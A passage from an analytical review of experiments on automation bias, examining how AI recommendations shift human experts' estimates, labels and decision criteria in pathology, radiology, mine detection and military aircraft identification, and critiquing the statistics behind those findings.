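|final − first| / (|final − first| + |final − advice|)

This variant always gives a value between 0 and 1, but it counts a move away from the advice as a move towards it. Suppose an expert first estimates 30%, the AI predicts 50%, and the expert ignores the AI but revises the estimate to 24% after a second look. The usual weight of advice is −0.30, while the variant gives 6/(6 + 26), or 0.19. If the second estimate is 36%, the variant gives 0.30. The average of these two values is about a quarter, so an expert who ignores the AI can appear to give it that much weight.

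In a more extreme case, the expert's two estimates and the AI's prediction are three independent and equally accurate readings of the image. On average, the second estimate is then as far from the first as from the AI's prediction, so the mean of the variant is 0.50 even if the expert never sees the prediction. The statistical model has a similar problem, because an accurate prediction will resemble the expert's second estimate whether or not the expert saw it. Real experts tend to repeat their own errors, which lowers the value expected without any influence, and the improvement in accuracy suggests that they did use the AI. But no expert made a second estimate without seeing the AI's prediction, so the experiment can't show how much of the 0.51 was due to the advice.

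The countdown raised the mean weight from 0.48 to 0.54, which Rosbach and colleagues interpret as stronger anchoring under time pressure. Sensible averaging could produce the same increase, because the countdown also raised the experts' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points when they worked without the AI. If the AI was as accurate as an expert without a countdown, the best weight would rise from 0.50 to 0.56. Hurried estimates probably also vary more from one occasion to the next, which would raise the measured weight even if people treated advice the same way.

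In the pathology experiment, more experienced experts had lower weights. Part of this difference could arise because they give more consistent estimates. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a similar pattern among radiologists who saw manipulated AI output, with an anchoring rate of 38.3% for the least experienced and 28.3% for the most experienced.

### From percentages to labels

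An operator who has to choose between "hostile" and "friendly" can't move part of the way towards the AI's recommendation. Rosbach and colleagues also looked at a yes-or-no question, whether the share of tumour cells reached the 25% required for a type of DNA test. In 67 of 560 estimates made with the AI, the expert moved to the AI's side of this threshold. The expert went from right to wrong in 38 of them and from wrong to right in 29. These switches therefore caused nine more errors than they corrected, although the AI made the experts' percentage estimates more accurate on average.

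The 38 harmful switches make up the 7% automation bias rate that Rosbach and colleagues report. Some of them would probably have happened without the AI, since an expert who estimates 24% one day may well estimate 27% two weeks later. The countdown did not make harmful switches more frequent, as 19 occurred with it and 19 without it. In these cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 points without it. With so few cases and such varied errors, this difference could easily be due to chance.

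The same weight on advice can change every label or none, depending on operators' initial estimates. Suppose an operator thinks a contact is 30% likely to be hostile, sees a system's estimate of 80% and moves 0.51 of the way towards it. The new estimate is about 56%, so an operator with a cutoff of 50% switches to "hostile". Another operator who gives the advice the same weight but starts at 10% ends at about 46% and keeps the label "friendly".

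*Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) proposes an "activation-integration" model, which separates whether advice changes a person's answer from how far the answer then moves. An operator who ignores half of the recommendations and fully adopts the other half has an average weight of 0.50 without ever choosing an answer in between. The pathology result therefore doesn't mean that operators would accept 51% of the labels that contradict them.

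### Two opposite pulls

A recommendation that the operator sees first can influence which evidence they look at. An operator who opens a contact and sees "friendly" may check its speed and altitude but skip its weapons and electronic emissions. Kunar and Watson (2023) explain in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* that inaccurate computer prompts in breast screening increase both missed cancers and false alarms. A prompt in the wrong place may draw attention away from a real tumour, but the same errors could occur if the amount of evidence readers require to report cancer depends on the prompt. Branch, Santana and Hegdé report in *Biasing Influence of 'Mental Shortcuts' on Diagnostic Decision-Making* that radiologists can also overlook breast cancer when they have earlier diagnostic information about the case.

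An operator who has to answer before seeing the AI's recommendation can become anchored to their own answer. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after an AI recommendation, participants gave the recommendation too little weight compared with their own first opinion. Their first judgments correlated with the recommendations at only 0.23, so the recommendations were far from a repeat of what they already thought. Experiments with human advisers have found the same discounting, so a dislike of algorithms can't be the whole explanation.

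People may hold on to a first answer for several reasons. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) mentions reluctance to waste effort already spent and a preference for evidence that confirms existing beliefs, and cites a finding that people regret reversed decisions more, even when reversing improved the outcome. *The Devil's Advocate*, which describes an experiment with 30 experienced rehabilitation physicians, argues that late advice makes a contradiction more obvious and can threaten senior experts' professional identity. But some discounting of late advice is reasonable, because an operator who has studied all the data needs a recommendation less than one who has just opened the contact.

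### The same advice in a different order

Fogliato and colleagues tested how the timing of AI advice affected 19 veterinary radiologists, who examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. An AI labelled every finding present or absent and gave a confidence score. One group saw the AI's answers together with the X-ray. The other group gave provisional answers first, then saw the AI's answers and could revise their own.

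The radiologists agreed with the AI more often when they saw its answers from the start, whether those answers were right or wrong. Those who answered first rarely changed their minds after seeing the AI's answers. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but the extra agreement improved their accuracy only marginally because they also adopted its errors. For critical or life-threatening findings, the order made little difference.

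This is good evidence that timing affects agreement, but it doesn't show whether the radiologists anchored on the AI, on their own first answers or on both. With only 19 participants split between two groups, individual differences could also matter. The researchers chose images on which experts tended to disagree, which gave advice more room to have an effect. Every answer also defaulted to "no", and only 7% of the findings were present.

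*Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, an experiment with physicians, reports more favourable results for answering first. Diagnoses were best when the advice came after an initial diagnosis, less good when it came with the clinical information, and worst without advice. The physicians who diagnosed first processed the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. They also benefited more from good advice that contradicted them. Unlike the veterinary radiologists, they engaged with the AI's reasoning, and they thought aloud as they worked. Both may have made them more willing to reconsider.

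Experiments with laypeople have had mixed results too. Fogliato and colleagues cite one in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had answered first, and another in which answering first improved accuracy slightly. In an earlier experiment by Fogliato and other colleagues, 531 people predicted whether offenders would be rearrested, and answering first had no detectable effect. Boskemper, Bartlett and McCarley varied when the advice appeared in their baggage task, and participants used it inefficiently at every timing.

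Early help can also work better. *It Depends on the Timing* reports that teams developing a product made better decisions when a chatbot helped them in the first half of the task rather than the second. However, the chatbot gave the teams information they needed, not a suggested answer.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of showing a label when the operator selects an object. The closest designs show the advice together with the X-ray or the clinical information. They suggest that operators would agree with the system more often, whether it is right or wrong, if the label appeared on selection rather than after they had given a provisional answer. The difference could be smaller on a radar display, because an operator who clicks on a dot may already have an impression of it from its movement.

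### Advice on request

An interface can also show a recommendation only when the operator asks for it. Fogliato and colleagues cite experiments in which advice on request, or advice that took a while to load, improved performance and reduced reliance on the AI but slowed decisions.

The weakness of this arrangement is that operators don't ask when they are confidently wrong. If the neutral operator in the earlier examples consults the 90% system only when the evidence is within 0.5 of the midpoint, and then always accepts the recommendation, they ask for help with 31% of the objects and are right 85% of the time. This is 10 points better than working alone but 5 points worse than accepting every recommendation. Almost half of the operator's original errors remain because the operator thought the evidence was clear and didn't ask.

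Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, built a system that gives advice only when it is likely to help. In a large experiment, people made better decisions with this system than with fixed advice. An operator who knows the rule can also take a recommendation as a sign that the system predicts they will make a mistake.

Access to AI advice can also make people less willing to say they don't know. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), the share of "I don't know" responses fell from 35% without advice to 1% with it. When correct answers earned money, it fell from 39% to 7%. Operators who can refer a doubtful object to a colleague may therefore do so less often. Answering before seeing the advice doesn't necessarily prevent this, since the veterinary radiologists who did so were less likely to want a colleague's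 opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

### Combining answers without showing advice

The system's label can be useful even if no operator sees it. Berger and colleagues propose a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI classify each case independently. If they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. When both people are equally accurate and all errors are independent,

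accuracy = p_H × p_AI + p_H × (1 − p_AI) × p_H + (1 − p_H) × p_AI × p_H

where p_H is the accuracy of each person and p_AI that of the AI. The first term covers the cases in which the first person and the AI are both right. In the other two, only one of them is right and the second person sides with that one. The second person thus settles a share p_H of the disagreements correctly. Showing the advice is better only if the advised operator settles a larger share correctly.

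With a p_H of 75% and a p_AI of 90%, the tree is right 90% of the time and needs a second person for 30% of the objects. An operator who saw the advice and accepted it at the average rates in Berger and colleagues' data (34% of correct and 20% of incorrect advice that contradicts them) would be right only 81% of the time. The ideal operator described earlier does slightly better than the tree, and one who accepted every recommendation would match it without a second person.

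Berger and colleagues compared the tree with ordinary advice in their ten datasets of 41,809 judgments by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin lesions, identifying fake videos and judging whether headlines were true. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, with a pooled estimate of 4.45 points. In four of the ten, the 95% interval for the difference included zero. The next table shows how often each method led to the right answer after an initial disagreement with the AI.

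| | Share of all cases | Right answer from the second person | Right answer from the advised person |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right, first person wrong | 21% | 71% | 34% |
| AI wrong, first person right | 13% | 47% | 80% |

The tree does much better when the AI is right and much worse when the AI is wrong. It does better overall because the AI was right in most of the disagreements. The second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, probably because some of the same cases mislead both people and AI systems.

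The comparison favours the tree in one respect, because the tree can draw on two people while the advised person works alone. Some of the gain may therefore come from the second person's judgment and not from hiding the advice. Nobody worked in a confirmation tree, and the researchers instead built the results from answers that people had given without advice. A real tie-breaker would know that the case was disputed and might treat it differently.

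Showing people the AI's advice worked better than the tree in some versions of a task in which they had to recognise fake hotel reviews. People were right only 51% of the time on their own, so they made poor tie-breakers, while the AI was right 87% of the time. Those who saw the AI's label and its stated accuracy did 6 percentage points better than the tree. In Berger and colleagues' model, showing advice works better when the AI is much more accurate than people and they readily accept its advice. It can also work better when people are only moderately accurate but have some ability to tell right advice from wrong. If people are more accurate than the AI, showing advice works better only if they are sceptical of it and good at recognising when it is right.

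The tree's advantage over advice also depends on the tie-breaker. For people whose unaided accuracy was in the lowest third, the tree was 17 points more accurate than advice when the tie-breaker came from the top third, but about 1 point less accurate when the tie-breaker came from the lowest third.

Hiding the recommendation keeps it from moving the operator's cutoff for the object, but also from correcting the operator's lean. Suppose the first operator and the tie-breaker both have Operator A's hit rate of 0.80 and false-alarm rate of 0.30, and the system is right 90% of the time. Together the three have a hit rate of 0.93 and a false-alarm rate of 0.13, which give a d′ of 2.58 and a c of −0.17. The d′ is far higher than A's 1.37, but the criterion is almost the same as A's −0.16. To correct a shared lean, an organisation would have to choose a tie-breaker with a different lean or otherwise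 change the operators' habits.

### The costs of holding advice back

Asking for a provisional answer before showing the AI's output does not always take more time. The two groups of veterinary radiologists spent about equally long on the task, though only one had to answer first. But ophthalmologists in *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023), who recognised the danger of anchoring, worried that measures against it would lengthen procedures. They disagreed about whether such measures would make diagnoses more accurate.

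Independent aggregation takes more human time. Across the ten datasets, a second person had to break the tie in 20% to 49% of cases. If each classification takes 12 seconds, one operator needs 20 minutes for 100 objects. With disagreements on 30% of them, the tie-breaker adds 6 minutes of work, and each disputed object takes at least 24 seconds even if the tie-breaker is available immediately. A hospital can often wait for a second reading, but an air-defence team may not be able to. Berger and colleagues suggest reserving the most skilled people for tie-breaking.

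Holding advice back also changes who is responsible for the result. Berger and colleagues argue that their procedure keeps people in charge because a human approves every final answer. However, the AI and the tie-breaker can together overrule the first operator. When the first operator and the AI agree on a wrong answer, nobody reviews it. An organisation may also have to explain why an operator classified a hostile aircraft as friendly without ever seeing the software's correct label. Showing the recommendation after a provisional answer avoids this problem and leaves the decision with one person, but that person may refuse to change a wrong answer.

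## How the overall tendency changes with the system's errors and with practice

An operator who classifies hundreds of objects with the same system learns what kinds of mistakes it makes. One system may raise many false alarms but rarely miss a threat, while another may miss more threats but nearly always be right when it reports one. This experience could change how the operator treats the system's recommendations, or it could change the operator's own decision tendency. Most experiments measure only the criterion over a whole block of advised decisions, so their results don't distinguish between the two changes.

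### Alarms and silence

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warning systems, distinguished compliance from reliance. Operators comply when they act on an alarm, and they rely on the system when they do nothing because it is silent. ("Reliance" usually has a broader meaning that covers any dependence on a recommendation.) When a system labels every object, the label "friendly" corresponds to silence.

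Operators have reason to stop acting on a system's alarms when some are false, and to stop relying on the absence of an alarm when the system misses targets. Designers can trade one kind of error for the other by moving the system's cutoff for raising an alarm. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, used two cutoffs in a simulated system that marks possible mines on sonar images of the seabed. Half of the images contained a mine, and the system classified about 83% of all images correctly at either cutoff.

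| | Low-false-alarm setting | High-false-alarm setting |
|---|---|---|
| Images with a mine that the system marks | 39 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Images without a mine that the system marks | 6 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| The system's own criterion c | +0.20 | −0.29 |
| Marked images that contain a mine | 87% | 79% |
| Unmarked images that contain no mine | 80% | 88% |

An operator should therefore trust a mark more readily at the low setting and the absence of a mark more readily at the high one. For a neutral operator with a d′ of 2, the ideal criterion at the low setting is −0.94 after a mark and +0.69 without one. At the high setting, it is −0.66 and +1.01. These differences nearly cancel over a whole block, so the ideal operator's overall criterion would be almost the same at both settings, +0.02 at the low one and −0.03 at the high one.

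Real operators might overreact to the false alarms. Knocton and colleagues describe a "cry-wolf" effect, in which people who have met many false alarms begin to ignore even correct ones, and cite evidence that people comply less as the share of true alarms falls. Swanson (2010), in *Response Criterion Placement Modulates the Effects of Graded Alerting Systems*, gives the example of the household smoke detector, whose low threshold makes it go off so often that people think it unreliable. She also cites an experiment in which operators relied less on a system because it was prone to misses. False alarms are far more common at work than in most experiments. If only one image in 100 contained a mine, about 94% of the marks at the low setting would be false, and about 96% at the high setting.

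A cry-wolf effect would make an operator less willing to report a mine when the system raises many alarms. But the operator could also shift the other way, by following marks about equally often whether the system makes many or few. They would then report more mines when there are more marks, copying the system's bias instead of compensating for it.

### One mine detector, two settings

Knocton and colleagues tested this with 70 people from a Canadian university community, whose average age was 20. Participants looked for mines that the experimenters had inserted into realistic sonar images, and clicked either on the mine or on a box labelled "no mine". They completed two blocks of 50 images alone and two blocks of 100 images with the system, one at each setting. Before each block with the system, the experimenters told half the participants the false-alarm rate and whether it was high or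 low. They didn't tell the other half that the rate had changed. Nobody received feedback on their decisions in the blocks with the system.

| | Participants' c, low-false-alarm setting | Participants' c, high-false-alarm setting |
|---|---|---|
| Not informed | 1.12 | 1.01 |
| Informed | 1.12 | 1.09 |

The uninformed participants were slightly more inclined to report a mine when the system raised more false alarms. The informed participants showed no significant change, and the interaction between information and setting was significant (F(1, 68) = 5.58, p = 0.021). On average, uninformed people shifted in the same direction as the system, and there was no sign of a cry-wolf effect. Knocton and colleagues consider this shift undesirable because mines were equally common in both blocks.

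But the uninformed participants could have shown this difference without acquiring a new habit, just because the high setting produces more marks. Suppose a neutral operator with a d′ of 2 lowers the criterion by 0.4 whenever a mark appears and raises it by 0.4 whenever none does, at either setting. Over a whole block, the criterion is then +0.05 at the low setting and −0.07 at the high one, a difference of 0.12, which is about what the uninformed group showed. If the operator instead makes half of the ideal adjustment for each setting, the difference almost disappears. Knowing the false-alarm rate may have helped the informed group do something like this, but the experiment did not measure the criterion separately for marked and unmarked images.

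The instructions are another possible explanation. According to the published version, the system might detect fewer mines at the high setting, but it actually detected more. Participants who read this would have had an extra reason to be wary of the marks.

The copying also probably did no harm. Half the images contained a mine, so a criterion above 1 is very conservative. Combined with an accuracy of 81 to 82%, it implies that participants missed about a third of the mines and raised hardly any false alarms, so a small shift towards answering "mine" brought them closer to neutral. The system did not help them much. They were right 84% of the time in their second block without it, and their sensitivity in that block was significantly higher than at the high-false-alarm setting. The comparison of criteria covered only the two blocks with the system, so it can't show whether either setting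 affected how participants classified images alone.

### Five interfaces and a lower threshold

The way a system presents its advice can also shift the overall criterion. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people in the United Kingdom word puzzles with misleading clues. Participants decided whether a particular theme was present among the 16 words in each puzzle. They solved ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without. The AI's advice came from stored GPT-4 answers, which the experimenters calibrated to be right 70% of the time.

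A control group worked without AI. The other participants used one of four interfaces. The next table compares each group's criterion with the control group's.

| Interface | Difference in c from the control group |
|---|---|
| Recommendation only | −0.19 |
| Recommendation with an explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 |
| Recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations | −0.21 |
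| Tools for exploring the evidence, without a recommendation | −0.09 (not significant) |

All three interfaces with a recommendation made people significantly more willing to say that the theme was present. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. People who explored the evidence without a recommendation took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation. Benk and Miller call this lower threshold for saying yes a "hidden bias", because looking only at accuracy would not reveal it. They want designers to preserve the threshold that people use when working alone.

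The statistical result is fairly strong, but a lower threshold was not necessarily worse. The model's estimate of the baseline criterion was 1.16, which means participants were very reluctant to report a theme. Reporting one also required picking out the words that supported it, which may have put some people off. Suppose a person has a d′ of 1 and half the puzzles contain the theme. Lowering the criterion c from 1.16 to 0.82, the largest change in the table, reduces misses from 75% to 63% and raises false alarms from 5% to 9%, so accuracy rises from 60% to 64%. The same change could be harmful in forensic analysis, the setting Benk and Miller have in mind, because a false accusation may be much worse than a missed suspect.

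Deferring to the AI on some puzzles could also have produced this shift. If the person in the example takes the answer of a neutral 70% system on one puzzle in ten, c falls by 0.17, and on two in ten it falls by 0.31. Sometimes copying a neutral adviser will make very conservative or very liberal people look more neutral. Benk and Miller would have had to take the recommendations away again to find out whether the threshold itself had moved.

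Ten puzzles per phase are very few for measuring a criterion. If five of them contain the theme, c can't exceed 1.38 after the usual correction for rates of 0 and 1, and one more correct "present" answer can lower it by 0.35. The differences in the table therefore correspond to roughly one extra "present" answer in ten or twenty puzzles. The group averages, from about 58 people each, are more reliable than individual scores.

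The evidence for differences between the interfaces is weaker than it looks in the table. A recommendation alone lowered c by 0.19 and the exploration tools without one lowered it by 0.09, but this gap of 0.10 is less than twice the standard error of either estimate (0.06). Only the interface with an explanation clearly differs from the one without a recommendation. The interfaces where c fell significantly from the first ten puzzles to the last ten were the one with an explanation and the one with a recommendation alone. Benk and Miller take this as evidence that people adapt to recommendations over time, but feedback also stopped between the two sets of puzzles, and people may have relied on the AI more without it.

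Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices. But all their participants were laypeople, and "expertise" meant how much they already knew about the task. Those who knew more had better sensitivity but not a different criterion. This doesn't show that recommendations shifted both groups equally, because that would require comparing the size of the shift at different levels of knowledge. It is even weaker evidence about professional analysts.

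### Once the advice stops

A change in decision tendency is clearest when it persists after the recommendations stop. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) reports three experiments in which people classified medical samples with or without a biased AI. Those who had worked with the AI kept making its errors when they continued alone, while those who had worked alone from the start did not make them.

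The researchers used the same kind of task in three further experiments, which *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) describes in detail. Participants saw fictitious tissue samples in which 20% to 80% of the cells were dark and the rest were light. The majority colour determined whether the patient had an invented disease. A dark majority meant "positive" for half the participants and "negative" for the other half. In the first phase, the AI's label appeared above each of 60 samples. It was right about 50 of them and wrong about the other ten, which all had the same proportion of dark cells. The experimenters then announced that the AI was off, and participants classified 25 more samples alone.

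In the third of these experiments, the AI was wrong about every sample with 60% dark cells. Of the three groups that made up the 243 participants, one worked alone throughout, one used the AI after reading a warning that such systems can be biased and make mistakes, and one used it without the warning. In the last row of the table, c is calculated from each group's average error rates in the final phase, with "mostly dark" as the answer to be detected.

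| | Alone throughout | AI with warning | AI without warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors on 60%-dark samples, first phase | 4% | 32% | 35% |
| Errors on 60%-dark samples, final phase | 6% | 15% | 24% |
| Errors on 40%-dark samples, final phase | 13% | 8% | 6% |
| c for "mostly dark", final phase | −0.21 | +0.18 | +0.42 |

People who had used the AI were less willing to call a sample mostly dark, even after the AI was turned off. They made more errors than the unaided group when 60% of the cells were dark but fewer when 40% were. A higher cutoff for "mostly dark" would produce this pattern, whereas a general loss of skill would have increased both kinds of error. The final phase included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no correct answer. People who had used the AI assigned these to the category the AI had favoured more often than the unaided group did. They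 had apparently learned to favour that category and did so even on samples on which the AI had never advised them.

The values of c are only rough because they come from group averages, and participants differed widely. In the unwarned group, the error rate on 60%-dark samples in the final phase had a mean of 24% and a standard deviation of 32 percentage points. Some participants must have copied the AI on most of these samples, while many others hardly copied it at all.

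When the experimenters asked afterwards, more than 80% of the participants who had used the AI reported noticing errors, and on average they put the error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. People could also do the task almost perfectly without the AI. Participants still picked up the AI's pattern, as people did with the dengue-heavy system.

It is much less certain how long such a tendency lasts. The final phase came straight after the first, the whole session took about 13 minutes, and only five of the last 25 samples were of the kind the AI had got wrong. The unwarned group's error rate on these had already fallen from 35% to 24%. Vicente and Matute mention one case in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeated exposure to a model's predictions. The change may have had other causes, but this single case makes it plausible that the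 effect also occurs in professionals over longer periods.

People do not always perform worse after an automated system's advice is removed. Swanson had 115 students look for an abnormally shaped cell among five. For 150 trials, four groups received advice from systems that favoured neither answer, while a fifth group worked alone. In the last 50 trials, nobody received advice. The groups' sensitivity did not differ significantly, and the previously aided groups scored slightly higher. Swanson did not analyse the criterion, so a change in the students' lean towards one answer could have gone unnoticed, though the systems had no lean that the students could have picked up.

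### What a warning changes

Vicente and Matute's 2026 experiments mainly tested whether a warning prevents people from adopting an AI's bias. In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and some read nothing about its accuracy. The next table shows the students' errors on the samples that the AI always got wrong.

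| Information about the AI | Errors with the AI on | Errors with the AI off |
|---|---|---|
| "20% are wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| "80% are correct" | 20% | 13% |
| None | 29% | 19% |

The groups fell in the order that would be expected if stressing errors made people more careful. However, only the "20% are wrong" and no-information groups differed significantly, and only in the second half of the phase with the AI. The two wordings never differed significantly from each other, and no groups differed significantly once the AI was off. Vicente and Matute recommend stating a system's error rate instead of its accuracy, but their experiment supports this only weakly.

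A general warning without figures worked better in the second experiment (198 participants). With the AI on, people who read the warning made errors on 17% of the samples the AI got wrong, compared with about 30% for the others. With the AI off, the rates were about 14% and 28%. The overall difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.005).

This warning was less successful in the third experiment. It made almost no difference while the AI was on (32% against 35%), and the difference afterwards (15% against 24%) was not significant. Vicente and Matute still conclude that the warning reduced the inherited bias, but their argument is indirect. In the final phase, the unwarned group made significantly more errors than the unaided group, and the warned group did not. However, the warned group's error rate was between the other two and did not differ significantly from either, so this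 experiment alone can't establish that the warning worked. A modest benefit is still the most likely interpretation, since the difference was in the same direction in all three experiments.

The warnings had no clear effect on how people classified samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. In the second experiment, the warned group assigned 59% of these samples to the category the AI had favoured and the unwarned group assigned 66%, but the difference was not significant. The wording in the first experiment made no significant difference for these samples either. A warning may therefore help people reject mistakes they can see, such as a "negative" label on a visibly positive sample, but do less to reduce a bias that appears only when the evidence is balanced. Doubtful contacts on a radar display are more like the balanced samples than the visibly positive ones.

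In these experiments, people could ignore the AI without doing worse because they hardly needed it. Where the system is better than the operator, a warning could do harm, since operators already tend to reject too much good advice. Vicente and Matute mention an experiment in which a warning about bias made people trust a fair model less. Telling operators what kind of errors to expect may be safer than telling them only to be careful. In the mine-detection experiment, participants who knew the false-alarm rate trusted the system more than the others did and did not adopt its decision tendency.

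### Advice that agrees with an existing lean

An operator who already tends to say "hostile" might accept a "hostile" recommendation more readily than a "friendly" one, and a system that often recommends "hostile" might then strengthen that tendency. This is plausible but hard to test by counting changed answers. If half of the objects are hostile, Operator A calls 55% of all objects hostile without advice, so a "hostile" recommendation can change A's label on at most 45% of objects and a "friendly" one on up to 55%. Advice that goes against the operator's tendency will therefore tend to change more labels, even if both kinds of advice influence the operator equally.

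von Felten and colleagues believe that their dengue-heavy system reinforced a bias people already had. The bias in question is base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how common each possibility is. Before the experiment, participants read that the common cold was the most prevalent human disease, that influenza was common, and that dengue was very rare, with only six locally acquired cases reported in Europe. In the fitted model, they initially chose dengue 0.63 times as often as a cold before seeing any advice, and influenza about as often as a cold (0.94 times). After advice, the figure for dengue was about 0.5 with the balanced system and about 1.1 with the dengue-heavy one.

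Whether this is reinforcement depends on the standard of comparison. According to the descriptions they had read, participants should almost never have chosen dengue for patients with unspecific symptoms, so 0.63 was already far too high, and the dengue-heavy system raised it further. But participants chose dengue less often than either of the other diseases, so the system's advice also went against their preference. The drift in their first answers shows that repeated advice can change people's expectations, but not that it changes them more when it agrees with what they already tend to answer.

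The same doubt applies to the correction that von Felten and colleagues report for the balanced system. Over time, participants using it chose influenza and dengue less often in their first answers, which brought them closer to the disease frequencies they had read about. But the patients in that condition were spread evenly over the three diseases, so a growing preference for "cold" did not necessarily match the cases participants saw. Each participant also used both systems, in random order, and may have carried habits from the first to the second.

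Vicente and Matute came closer to a direct test. They expected people in doubt to prefer calling a sample positive, because missing a sick patient seems worse than alarming a healthy one. Wrong "positive" recommendations from an AI should then mislead more people than wrong "negative" ones. This happened in their first experiment (p = 0.003 with the AI on), although they had not planned the comparison. They designed the second and third experiments to check it, and the effect was not significant in either (p = 0.27 and p = 0.06). In the second, unwarned people made more errors after wrong "positive" recommendations than after wrong "negative" ones (35% against 24%), but those who had read the warning made slightly fewer (15% against 19%).

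These results neither confirm nor exclude a small effect. Vicente and Matute did not measure whether participants actually preferred "positive", and laypeople judging invented patients may have had no such preference. The unaided group in the third experiment did lean measurably towards "mostly dark", perhaps because dark cells stand out more. The AI in that experiment pushed people in the opposite direction, and unwarned participants made errors on 35% of the samples it got wrong. In the first experiment, the AI's errors matched this lean, and uninformed participants made errors on 29% of the samples it got wrong. The comparison is loose because the participants came from different populations, but it gives no reason to think that advice had more influence when it matched people's existing lean.

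The best evidence that people and AI systems can strengthen a shared bias comes from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. Interacting with biased AI systems increased people's own biases significantly more than interacting with other people did. Glickman and Sharot attribute this partly to how people perceive AI and partly to AI systems' tendency to exaggerate the biases in their data.

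A classifier can exaggerate the tendencies of the operators whose labels it learns from. Suppose a group of operators labels one type of doubtful contact "hostile" 55% of the time, and engineers train a classifier to match the operators' labels as often as possible. If it can't distinguish these contacts from one another, it does best by calling all of them hostile, which matches 55% of the labels. An even mixture of the two labels would match only 50%. The classifier thus turns the operators' slight tendency into a fixed rule. When the same operators receive its recommendations, their next set of labels may be even more one-sided. This loop requires only that people move towards the advice they receive, not that they find advice more persuasive when it agrees with them.

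Separating these explanations would require an experiment that first measures each operator's decision tendency in two unaided blocks, to allow for regression to the mean. It would then randomly assign liberal and conservative operators to systems that are equally sensitive but favour either "hostile" or "friendly". A final unaided block would show whose decision tendency had changed. If agreement matters in itself, the system that favours "hostile" should shift liberal operators more than conservative ones, after adjusting for the fact that it can change fewer of the liberal operators' labels.

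## What experiments in threat detection have found

Experiments with aircraft, baggage and simulated combat are closer to an operator's work than tasks with coloured dots or word puzzles, which are convenient for measuring how people use advice but very unlike that work. A few of these experiments tested future officers or professional screeners.

### Friendly or enemy aircraft

The largest experiment of this kind, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. Participants had to tell their own country's military aircraft from an adversary's by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They first practised on five clear images without a time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then had 7 or 10 seconds for each of ten more images. Five were easier, and the other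 five completely hid one of the three features.

The experiment randomly assigned each of the ten images to one of nine conditions. Eight conditions used the two-stage design, varying whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still being tested, and whether its recommendation was right or wrong. In the ninth, the control, participants received no recommendation and could not revise their answers, so this condition can't show how often people change an answer only because they get a second look.

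Participants changed their first answer on 23% of the trials with advice. About half of the recommendations were right, so about half contradicted the first answer, regardless of the participant's skill. If nearly all the changes followed a contradiction, participants accepted roughly 46% of the recommendations that contradicted them.

The average switch rates for each condition suggest a mixed picture. People switched most often for the human analyst when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but more often for the AI when the adviser was described as still in testing. Both differences were small, and the description of the testing changed the switch rate by less than 2 percentage points. In the statistical model of all trials, people appear to have switched 4.5 points more often for an AI, but the 90,160 trials include about 10,000 from the control condition, where nobody could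 switch. If people had switched equally often for both kinds of adviser, counting the control trials as human-adviser trials would by itself produce a gap of 4 to 5 points.

Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how much people already knew about AI, which they measured with an index combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted switch rate after AI advice was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, rose to 25% as the index increased, and fell to 16% at the top. They interpret this as algorithm aversion among people who know nothing about AI, automation bias among those who know a little, and better judgment among those who know a lot. But the switch rate counts switches to right and wrong advice equally, so people in the middle may have been more gullible or just more open to help.

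Like any switch rate, these figures also don't show whether advice made people readier to call an aircraft hostile.

### Cadets, civilians and wrong advice

In 2025, *What is Human in Judgment?* gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. The cadets switched less often, but the paper reports two sets of rates: 14% for cadets and 23% for civilians in its summary tables, and 6.5% and 11.6% in its text. The tables are more credible because they explicitly cover only trials with advice, and their civilian rate matches the 23% in the full survey.

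To look for automation bias, the researchers examined only the AI advice given on easier images, where participants could check the answer themselves. Civilians followed wrong advice in 9.0% of cases and cadets in 3.9%. A statistical model of the same behaviour predicts 18.2% for civilians and 8.3% for cadets. The model's figures differ because they have a different denominator.

The lower percentages are calculated from 1,592 civilian trials and 516 cadet trials. These totals are consistent with counting every easier image shown with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. For example, 702 civilians with five easier images each, and an AI adviser in four of the nine conditions, would produce about 1,560 trials. The model uses only the trials with wrong advice, about half as many, so its percentages are about twice as high. Even these include trials where the participant's first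 answer was already wrong, so the advice could not mislead them. Excluding those trials would raise the rates further, as the last row of the table shows, assuming participants were as accurate on the easier images as they had been in practice.

| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to wrong AI advice | 143 | 20 |
| Share of all easier trials with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Share of those with wrong advice, as predicted by the model | 18.2% | 8.3% |
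| Share of those with wrong advice and a right first answer (estimate) | 35% | 11% |

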